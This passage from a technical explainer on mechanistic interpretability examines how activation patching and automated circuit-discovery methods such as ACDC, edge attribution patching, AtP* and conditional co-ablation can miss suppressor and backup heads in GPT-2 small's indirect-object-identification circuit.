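| Direct effect | All later components | None | 3 | 3 |
| Path from M to N | Everything except N's input from M and what follows from it | One per pair, plus one per sender | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Denoising (PIE) | The corrupted prompt | One per component | 0.3 | 3 |
| INT | Nothing new; compares the four runs | None | 0 | −2.7 |

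The run counts leave out the clean and corrupted runs, which all the measures can share. Positive values support the right answer.

An analyst who compares only noising with denoising will miss a suppressor that works the same way on both prompts. This is a realistic worry because many of the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* respond roughly in proportion to the earlier signal.

### Head 9.9 and the other name movers

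Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, in which the corrupted sentence kept the same template but had unrelated names. The table gives some of the averages, with ranks out of 144 from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
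| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup head | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 10.2 | Backup head | +0.126 | −0.074 | +0.052 | 11 | 29 |
| 11.2 | Backup head | −0.361 | +0.002 | −0.359 | 142 | 141 |
| 10.7 | Negative head | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
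| 11.10 | Negative head | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Detects the repeated name | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |

The values for head 9.9 closely match the second version of the example. It is the most helpful head in the model when measured by denoising, but the interaction removes 89% of its effect. The problem is worse for head 9.6, which looks like the third most harmful head when measured by noising, even though it copies the right name.

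Copy suppression might explain this pattern. Head 10.7 works by attending to "Mary" in the text, and the corrupted sentence doesn't contain that name, so 10.7 would have nothing to attend to when 9.9's clean output appears there. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't mention copy suppression and describe the pattern as backup compensation. Backup heads could also produce it, because they too can copy "Mary" only if it is in the text.

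Their results for pairs of heads offer some evidence on this. The cross-interaction between two heads is how much ablating one changes the effect of the other, and it is the same in both directions. Ablating the three name movers raises the NIE of head 10.7 from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52. By symmetry, ablating head 10.7 first would raise the joint effect of the name movers by the same amount. The equivalent figures for the eight backup heads sum to 1.06, although this sum ignores interactions among the backups.

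Head 10.7 therefore masks much of the name movers' combined effect, so copy suppression is a plausible part of the explanation for 9.9. This result doesn't show how much of 9.9's own interaction comes from 10.7. One could measure that by repeating the four runs with 10.7 and 11.10 frozen at the values they had before each patch, and checking how much of the −2.281 remains.

### What the negative heads depend on

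The negative heads rank at the bottom under both noising and denoising, so either method reveals them if the analyst keeps components with negative effects. The size of their negative effect depends on other heads. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the NIE of head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of head 11.10, from −0.83 to −0.41. The negative effect shrinks in all eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative head.

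The S-inhibition heads could affect the negative heads by at least two routes. They steer the name movers towards "Mary", which gives the negative heads more to suppress. They might also feed the negative heads directly, as the weights of 11.10 suggest. A cross-interaction can't distinguish the two routes, but path patching from 8.6 to each negative head could.

### Two kinds of backup head

A negative interaction is not enough to show that a head acts as a backup. All four of the backup heads that behave like name movers have one, and they rank between 15th and 128th by NIE, compared with 4th to 12th by PIE. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, three of these four heads (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had nearly the same effect as before. Head 9.0 can't respond to the ablation because none of the name movers is in an earlier layer.

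Other backup heads do take over when the name movers are removed. The NIE of head 10.2 grows from +0.05 to +0.31, although its interaction is small. Head 11.2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), although its interaction is practically zero. A single head's interaction therefore doesn't show whether that head is a backup, because it measures only how much the head's effect depends on which prompt supplies the rest of the run.

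### What denoising misses

Denoising finds the name movers clearly, but ranking components by PIE instead would miss a different part of the circuit. Nine heads in the early and middle layers help to detect that "John" occurs twice. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE, in 19th place. Head 8.6, the most helpful head by NIE, also drops to 133rd by PIE.

The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so pasting in one head's signal about a repetition achieves little when everything else it works with is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND gate, in which several components have to work together. They illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize":

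1. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron recognises the combination and raises the logit of "Prize".

If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising the head breaks the behaviour, but denoising it restores nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean output already reflects both words.

Noising misses the components of an OR gate, where either of two components is enough. But the direction of the gap between NIE and PIE doesn't always fit an AND or an OR gate. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, yet 5.5 loses part of its effect when 8.6 is ablated because the two work in series, while 10.7 does less harm because there is less for it to oppose. The sign of the interaction is a reason to investigate how a head interacts with others, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

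The PIE also varies considerably across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, its standard deviation is larger than its average size.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Every patching result concerns the difference between two particular prompts. If the clean sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give the drink, an analyst could corrupt it in several ways, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain:

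| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is right, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is right, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

The choice of corrupted prompt can reverse a conclusion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the NIE and PIE rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With swapped names, the interactions nearly disappear, and noising leaves the induction heads out of the top 26. One of those heads, 5.5, ranks second with unrelated names.

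The swap also keeps "Mary" in the text, so a suppressor that needs to find the name can act in all four runs, as in the first version of the three-node example. Measuring the direct effect is therefore still worthwhile even when noising and denoising agree. The swap also makes denoising harder to interpret, because the corrupted run favours "John". A patch that merely damages the model will lower the "John" logit and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately as well as their difference.

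### Combinations the model never produces

Freezing and patching both create combinations of activations that wouldn't occur on any real prompt. If you ablate M and freeze N, N still writes −2.7 against a prediction that is no longer there. Denoising head 9.9 inserts a strong signal for "Mary" into a sentence that never mentions her. The PIE of 2.575 therefore describes an artificial situation, and we shouldn't expect ablating the head in normal use to have that large an effect.

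The measurements can still be useful despite this, since what a component contributes along one route is already a hypothetical question. But a later component may respond strangely to an input it never normally gets, and the result would then partly reflect that response. Taking replacement values from a real prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The four-run formula also requires values from a real prompt. Mean ablation inserts an average that may not correspond to any input, so there is no matching corrupted run for calculating the PIE and the interaction.

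### Normalisation

An ablation can change the scaling factor in the final normalisation even when all other heads and MLPs are frozen. Logit attribution holds this factor fixed, but Wang and colleagues' version of path patching recalculates it, so the two methods can give different direct effects for the same head.

The difference can reverse the sign. In the earlier example, a 2% rescaling adds 0.3 to a logit of 15. Removing a head that had added only 0.1 would therefore raise the logit by about 0.2, even though the head supported the right answer. Rushing and Nanda saw this when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or MLP could have caused it.

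To separate the effect of rescaling by the normalisation from that of later components that counteract the direct effect, they froze all later components twice, once with the normalisation fixed and once with it free to respond. The difference between the two results is the effect of rescaling. If the total effect is still much smaller than the direct effect after accounting for rescaling, some later head or MLP must be responding, and path patching can help find it.

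## How circuit-discovery algorithms drop cancelled components

Measuring each component in several ways is slow, even in a model with 144 heads, so researchers often use an algorithm that automatically scores or removes parts of the network and returns a circuit. The algorithm usually evaluates each part by a single number, which can be small for a component whose effects cancel.

### Pruning the three-node example

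Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which removes edges from the network's graph one at a time:

1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Work backwards from the output. At each component, go through the incoming edges, starting with those from later layers.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.
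4. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revisits a decision.

In the three-node example, M writes 3, the suppressor N writes −0.9M, and the output Y is 0.3. Suppose the corrupted prompt sets M to zero and the threshold is 0.5. For simplicity, the table applies the threshold to the output itself instead of the KL divergence. It compares pruning whole components with pruning edges, testing later components first as ACDC does.

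| Pruning rule | Tests in order | What remains | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, penalising any change | Without N the output moves by 2.7, so N stays. Without M it moves by 0.3, so M goes. | N | 0 |
| Components, penalising only lost performance | Without N the output rises to 3, so N goes. Without M it then falls from 3 to 0, so M stays. | M | 3 |
| Edges, penalising any change | Without N→Y the output moves by 2.7, without M→Y by 3, and without M→N by 2.7, so all stay. | All three edges | 0.3 |

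The first rule leaves a suppressor in the circuit without the component it suppresses. The second leaves M with an output ten times the model's, which looks like excellent performance if the analyst only checks whether the circuit can do the task.

The order of the tests matters too. If component pruning tests M first, removing M changes the output by only 0.3, so the algorithm drops it. N then has no input, so removing it doesn't change the output, and the algorithm drops N as well. Both component rules end with an empty circuit.

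### Why pruning edges helps, and when it doesn't

Removing the edge from M to Y removes M's direct contribution, but N still reads M and writes −2.7. Each test therefore affects only one of M's two routes, so the routes' effects can't cancel, as they can when pruning a component removes both routes at once.

An algorithm that prunes edges still drops N if its rule penalises only lost performance. Removing N→Y raises the output, so the algorithm removes that edge. M→N then has no effect, so the algorithm removes it too. Only M→Y remains, with an output of 3.

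Edge pruning can also fail when it penalises any change in the output. Suppose an earlier component E supplies everything M needs. The edge from E to M carries the signal for both of M's routes, so removing it moves the output by only 0.3, and the algorithm prunes it. M is then cut off from the input. Conmy and colleagues also delete edges that don't lie on a path from the input, since those edges carry only corrupted values. That step would delete the rest of this circuit. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads feed the name movers in a similar way, but the cancellation there is far from complete, and the S-inhibition heads' total effects are large enough to find.

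Suppression can also be spread over many small components. Suppose six suppressors that each write −0.45 replace N, and ACDC's rule measures how much each removal increases the circuit's distance from the full model. Removing the first suppressor's edge to the output adds 0.45 to the distance, which is below the threshold, so ACDC removes it. The same happens with the other five, and the output climbs from 0.3 to 3. ACDC then tests M's edge to the output. Removing it drops the output to 0, which is closer to 0.3 than 3 is, so ACDC removes that edge too. All seven edges are now gone, although no single removal exceeded the threshold.

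A single edge can also have opposite effects at different positions in the text or on different prompts. An algorithm that tests the edge across all of them at once measures only the net effect.

### The negative heads in ACDC's own results

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using 50 sentences from one template. With a KL divergence threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the published 26-head circuit. They include name movers and S-inhibition heads, but neither of the two negative heads.

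With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges between negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. It also kept many heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold.

When ACDC used logit difference as its metric, it looked for edges that help to raise the logit difference. Removing a negative head raises it, so ACDC missed those heads. KL divergence penalises changes in both directions, but not equally. The model's mean logit difference on these sentences was 4.11. If the two names were the only possible tokens, raising the difference by 1.25, roughly what ablating head 10.7 does, would give a KL divergence of about 0.009, while lowering it by the same amount would give 0.019. The model would already give "Mary" a probability of about 98%,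 so raising the difference further would barely change its predictions. The real model has thousands of other tokens to choose from, but 0.009 does lie between the threshold at which ACDC missed the negative heads and the one at which it found them.

They also measured how well three methods recovered the edges of the published circuit, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing:

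| Method | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing (a learned mask) | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance score (an absolute gradient score) | 0.789 | 0.836 |

With the logit difference, ACDC did little better than guessing, while the gradient score, which ignores signs, did slightly better than before. If signed pruning loses negative heads, we would expect this pattern. But those heads account for only part of the published circuit's 1,041 edges, so they can't explain the whole drop. The effect of the metric also varied by task. ACDC's score fell from 0.853 to 0.461 on comparing years, but only from 0.982 to 0.972 on completing Python documentation.

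Some of the circuits they found by optimising the logit difference reached values over 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Like M on its own, these circuits do the task more strongly than the full model does.

An obvious fix is to penalise both increases and decreases in the logit difference, and Conmy and colleagues tried two versions. The first compared the circuit with the full model after each removal. It was unstable, and the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. Whenever the circuit's value was above the model's, ACDC discarded components that it would otherwise have kept, just as it discards M after the six suppressors. The second version penalised the absolute size of each step. This rule is right for three nodes, but on IOI, where the graph has thousands of edges, it did even worse than the ordinary logit difference. They don't explain why.

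### Gradient scores

ACDC runs the model at least once for each edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by multiplying each activation's change by a gradient, which combines every route from the component to the output. For M, the gradient is 1 along the direct route and −0.9 through N, for a total of 0.1. Ablating M changes its activation by −3, so the estimated effect is −0.3. M ranks near the bottom because its total effect is small, and a better approximation wouldn't change that because the estimate is already exact.

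Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, does the same for edges. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, takes the absolute value and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. Before taking absolute values, the scores in the example are:

M→Y: −3 × 1 = −3

N→Y: 2.7 × 1 = 2.7

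M→N: −3 × −0.9 = 2.7

All three edges rank high. M's score as a component is the signed sum of its two outgoing edges' scores, −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, which hides its importance. Adding the absolute values instead gives 5.7. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes scoring components by summing the absolute scores of all edges attached to them. But the edge from E to M still scores only −0.3, because that edge's gradient already combines both of M's routes.

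EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the intact model and itself is zero, which is the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific scores such as the logit difference.

A later version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), avoids this problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the method as averaging the gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. With one step, it is the same as EAP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) used five steps. On the three tasks it checked, circuits found with any number of steps above two reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, although the scores were poor approximations of what patching would measure.

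Averaging the gradient helps when the network's response is nonlinear, but it doesn't separate routes that cancel. The three-node example is linear, so its gradient is the same at every step and M's component score stays at −0.3.

Combining EAP-IG with KL divergence can also give a suppressor's edge the wrong sign. On the path from the corrupted input to the clean one, the example's output rises from 0 to 0.3, never exceeding the model's value. Lowering the output within that range moves it further from the model's value. Because N lowers the output, the method estimates that removing N→Y would improve the match, but removing it would actually raise the output to 3. Selecting edges by absolute score still keeps N→Y, but keeping only edges whose removal is estimated to worsen the match would drop it, even though KL divergence penalises changes in both directions.

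*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the gradient estimate with second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranks 7th on IOI by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves the head up to 12th. Because the correction brings the estimate closer to the total effect, it can recover a head that the gradient underestimates, but not one like M, whose total effect is small.

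### AtP* and GradDrop

GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, is one of two corrections in Kramár and colleagues' method AtP*. It scores each component as follows:

score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

L is the number of layers. GradDrop divides the sum by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. It takes absolute values before averaging, so the large estimate that appears when N's layer is blocked can't cancel against the others.

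But the average is less effective in deeper models. In the earlier example, where the ordinary estimate for M was only −0.003, GradDrop's score was about 0.28 in a 12-layer model. It would be about 0.09 in a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, because the one informative estimate is averaged with 34 uninformative ones. Using the largest blocked estimate instead would give 3 at any depth, but would be more sensitive to errors.

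GradDrop takes an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs. It helped less over many prompts, because accidental cancellation tends to be prompt-specific. But averaging over prompts won't reveal a component that a later head opposes on every prompt.

For edges, the AtP* paper recommends a version of the method without GradDrop. An analyst can already find cancelling routes by looking at the separate edges leaving a component, so the extra computation is harder to justify.

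The other correction deals with attention. A head turns its raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when almost all the attention is on one position. The gradient there is close to zero even if a larger change would move the attention elsewhere. AtP* therefore recalculates the attention weights whenever the patched activation is a query or a key, the two vectors that a head compares to compute its attention scores. This matters for head 10.7, whose suppression depends on where it attends. But when the patched component is name mover 9.9, AtP* still estimates its effect on 10.7's attention with an ordinary gradient.

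Kramár and colleagues tested all these methods on how well they find the components with the largest total effects, so ranking M near the bottom is correct by this standard. They acknowledge that a component's total effect is smaller when later components compensate.

### Self-repair within a single head

The softmax can also hide a position's importance because attention weights must sum to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin et al., 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

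Suppose a head gives 49% of its attention to each of two positions that both hold the value 2, and 2% to a position that holds 0. Its output is 1.96. If you block one of the first two positions, nearly all of its attention moves to the other, and the output falls only to 1.92. Blocking both lowers it to 0. The gradient of the output with respect to either position's attention score is only about 0.49 × (2 − 1.96) = 0.02. Both positions therefore look unimportant, although the output depends on having at least one of them.

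Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the gradient calculation by adjusting the softmax temperature, holding the normalisation's scaling factor fixed and rescaling some of the gradients. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. At twice the normal temperature, the third position in the example would receive 9% of the attention, so the head's average would fall further below 2 and the gradient for the other two positions would no longer be close to zero.

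Edin and colleagues report that GIM produced the best results on circuit localisation across several models, and that each of the three changes contributed. They also say that the theory behind the improvements needs more work.

GIM addresses redundancy between positions, not the opposition between M and N. Copy suppression passes through a softmax, so GIM would change the estimated strength of the route from name mover 9.9 through head 10.7. But GIM would still add that route to 9.9's direct route, and the two could still cancel.

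### Learned masks

Another family of methods trains a mask that assigns each component or edge a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the normal activation, 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training balances matching the model's output against switching off as many components or edges as possible. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, which rounds every mask value to 0 or 1 at the end. Bayat Makou and colleagues list Edge Pruning and DiscoGP as more recent methods that learn masks.

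Masks have an advantage over greedy pruning because training can optimize the mask values of M and N jointly. Suppose each mask value must be 0 or 1, and each component kept adds a penalty of λ. Keeping both adds 2λ, while dropping both adds 0.3 for lost accuracy. Training then keeps both if λ is below 0.15 and drops both otherwise, but it never keeps N without M.

This advantage can disappear if the mask can take values in between during training. With mask values m and n for the two components,

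Y = 3m − 2.7mn

The full model has m = n = 1 and Y = 0.3. Setting m = 0.1 and n = 0 also gives Y = 0.3 with one fewer component, because reducing M to a tenth has the same effect as keeping it at full strength and having N cancel nine tenths of it. More prompts wouldn't distinguish the two settings, because N cancels the same fraction of M on every prompt. Rounding then sets m to 0, which removes M as well as N. Training methods usually push mask values towards 0 or 1, which makes this less likely, but it is worth checking the values before rounding.

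If the objective rewards only task performance, keeping N does not improve the score. Training therefore sets m to 1 and n to 0, which gives an output of 3, as greedy pruning does.

### Scores that cancel across positions

ACDC and EAP usually treat an edge as the same at every position in the text, so EAP has to combine the edge's scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) showed that this can miss important edges. For example, an edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another has a total score of only 5.

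To measure the problem, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in two ways. One ranking summed absolute scores over all positions and sentences. The other summed signed scores over positions within each sentence, then summed the absolute values of those totals over sentences. As a control, they compared rankings from the same method on different subsets of the data.

| Edges compared | Share that differs between the two methods | Share that differs in the control |
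|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

Cancellation across positions therefore changes about one in six of the top 1% of edges, well beyond what the choice of sentences explains.

However, adding absolute scores can rank an edge with a small effect at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared summed absolute scores with each edge's largest absolute score, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with 3.6% in the control.

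Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) avoids both problems by scoring each edge separately at each position. It also scores the attention connections that move information between positions. On the year-comparison task, its circuits had far fewer edges than those from ordinary EAP and matched the model about as well.

Scores for separate positions are easy to combine across sentences with the same structure. When the structure varies, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as "subject", and treat each span as one position. They add signed scores within each span and average them over sentences, so effects of opposite sign can still cancel within a span or between sentences.

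None of this separates M from N if both act at the same position, as the name movers and negative heads do at the end of an IOI sentence.

### The choices that decide what survives

The same circuit-discovery algorithm can keep or drop cancelled components depending on a few settings, which papers don't always report prominently.

Whether an algorithm can find suppressors depends partly on whether it uses the sign of a score to select components. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps only heads whose ablation hurts the target task more than it hurts matched control tasks. A second search in the same study repeatedly adds the head whose removal causes the largest further drop. Both rules suit a search for heads that retrieve information, but they exclude suppressors by design. To find suppressors as well, an analyst can select heads by the absolute value of their scores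 and keep the sign as a label.

The sign also affects how large a circuit seems, as Oskin's counts of 53 and 23,971 components for the same model showed. Dividing by a signed total can seriously distort components' shares when the total is small. In the example, M's share of the output is 3/0.3, or 1,000%, and N's is −900%. Oskin describes another method that passes such shares back through several layers, which compounds the distortion. The method's developers found that signed totals made the ranking no better than chance, and fixed this by setting the minimum divisor to a fraction of the absolute total.

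The choice of metric matters separately from the sign of the score. KL divergence increases when a negative head is removed, while a signed logit difference improves. But KL divergence also responds to changes in every other token's probability, which may be one reason ACDC returned so many extra heads at the threshold where it found the negative ones. A component that appears only under KL divergence may be a suppressor, so an easy check is to run the search with each metric and compare the circuits.

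Pruning order matters whenever components can compensate for each other. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing the heads within each layer in increasing index order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar instability when they ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits from prompts with common or rare tokens, and the circuits differed even between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt. Yet edges found with one kind of prompt generally worked for the others too. The researchers explain that when several edges are individually dispensable, small differences in the input can change which ones greedy pruning keeps.

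One suggestion is to keep the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out arbitrary choices, but it can't recover a component that every run drops for the same reason.

The last choice is whether to average scores over prompts before or after taking absolute values. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models that process protein sequences, averages over 500 pairs of inputs and then ranks components by the absolute value of the average. This gives a low score to a head whose effects on different inputs cancel. The head importance score and AtP* take the absolute value for each pair first, so these effects don't cancel. However, random errors then no longer average out, and neither do effects that the researcher balanced the prompts to remove.

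Kramár and colleagues measure how much the order matters with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects over prompts| / sum of |effects| over prompts

The ratio is 1 for a head that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, and 0.5 for a head that adds 2 on three quarters of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest. They found frequent cancellation of this kind on IOI. An analyst who has stored the effect on each prompt can calculate the ratio without running the model again. The ratio is 0 for M because M's total effect, though small, has the same sign on every prompt. Finding M therefore still requires scoring its routes separately.

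## Finding hidden components by ablating several at once

In the three-node example, ablating M lowers the output by 0.3 while the suppressor N is working, but by 3 once N is ablated too. Ablating components together can therefore expose an effect that single ablations hide, even if the analyst doesn't know which later component is suppressing it. Choosing which combinations to try is difficult because there are so many. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) subsets in all.

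### The interaction of a pair

Let the effect of an ablation be the amount by which it lowers the score. The interaction of two components is the part of their joint effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating the first − effect of ablating the second

Ablating M has an effect of 0.3, and ablating N has an effect of −2.7. Ablating both leaves an output of 0, which is an effect of 0.3. The interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 − (−2.7) = 2.7. This is how much M's effect grows when N is removed first, and also how much N's effect changes when M is removed first, from −2.7 to 0.

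The same calculation for other kinds of pair shows what an interaction can and can't distinguish:

| Pair | Effect of first alone | Effect of second alone | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and the suppressor N | 0.3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| M and the backup R | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| A and B, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| P and Q, which write 3 and −2.7 independently | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
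| Two components that are both required | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A positive interaction means that at least one component hides some of the other's effect, but it doesn't show whether the cause is suppression or backup. Both give the same value, and the only way to distinguish them is to measure the effect of ablating the second component alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls non-additive effects the signature of redundancy. It compares ablating five induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with ablating the whole group of heads that their weights connect them to. Redundancy is a reasonable interpretation there, but a suppressor in the group could also make the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects.

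Groups of components can interact in the same way. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zero-ablated the three name movers and the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The logit difference started at 2.57 and fell by 0.28 when they removed the name movers, by 0.30 when they removed the backups, and by 1.30 when they removed both. The interaction is therefore 0.72, which is larger than the two separate effects combined (0.58). Ablating a random set of the same size had roughly additive effects.

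*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable interactions between components in different layers of a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It also reports that zeroing a component can have a very different effect from patching in its value from another input, so all the effects in the formula need to be measured with the same kind of ablation.

Testing every pair can still miss hidden components. If any one of three components can hold the output at 3, removing one or two of them changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the output. The three-way interaction is the joint effect of removing all three minus the single effects and the pairwise interactions. Here the single effects and pairwise interactions are all zero, so the three-way interaction equals the whole joint effect.

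### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching all combinations by starting from components that the analyst already knows about, which they call the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, looks for components that matter more once this set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure the size of its effect.
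3. Ablate the whole primary set and store the new logits.
4. Ablate each candidate in addition to the primary set, and measure the size of its effect relative to step 3.
5. Subtract the first size from the second and rank the candidates by the result.

In symbols, with S for the primary set and u for a candidate,

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

An ablation's size is the variance of the logit changes it causes across the whole vocabulary, not just the two names. Each token is weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, and the variance is averaged over prompts. An ablation that raises every logit equally has size zero because it doesn't change the prediction.

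Subtracting the intact effect gives a score of zero to any component that is equally important in both conditions, however large its effect, because such a component isn't a backup.

With three name movers in the primary set, a candidate could have seven interactions with them: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the logits when all three are ablated is exactly the sum of these interactions. One extra ablation per candidate therefore measures the sum without measuring each interaction separately, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel. For the 141 remaining heads, the method takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567.

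### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to any score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. Their proof uses a small example, which simplifies to

output = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the output.

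In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating either the backup or n has no effect, and the gradient is zero for both. They also have the same activation, so any score based on these quantities is the same for both. After the primary set is ablated, the output equals b. Ablating the backup then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

The proof leaves open some ways of finding a backup without removing the primary set. One is to inspect the weights, which connect b, but not n, to the output. Denoising can also reveal the backup if the corrupted prompt switches off the primary set, because restoring b would then raise the output. Comparing components with one another provides further information that the proof doesn't consider. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads in the intact model by how closely their activity tracked that of the name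 movers, they found the backups almost as well as with CoAx.

### Recovering the backup heads

To test the method, they supplied the three name movers as the primary set and checked how highly it ranked the published circuit's eight backup heads among the 141 remaining heads. The ROC-AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

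| Score used to rank the heads | Name movers present or removed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | Present | 0.603 |
| GradDrop (from AtP*) | Present | 0.665 |
| Similar activity to the name movers | Present | 0.93 |
| Size of effect, without subtracting | Removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| GradDrop, with the same subtraction | Both | 0.938 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |

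In the headline result, CoAx reaches 0.941, while GradDrop, the best of the standard scores for the intact model, reaches 0.665. The gap depends somewhat on the kind of ablation. With mean instead of zero ablation, single ablation reaches 0.753 and CoAx 0.974. Most of the gain comes from comparing the two conditions, since GradDrop does about as well as CoAx when it uses the same subtraction.

Because only eight of the 141 heads were backups, a ranking with an ROC-AUC of 0.941 can still include many false positives among its top heads. The top eight heads contained only four of the backups, and the top 20 contained six.

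The test is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers, which is close to what CoAx measures. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of them among the original eight, and CoAx recovered the five with a ROC-AUC of 0.983.

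The backup heads become more important in response to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to just any serious damage to the model. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much removing them hurt the task, how much it changed the output, and how deep in the model they were. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

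The result also depends on the quality of the primary set, which the analyst has to supply. Leaving out correct heads seems to do less harm than including wrong ones. A single name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

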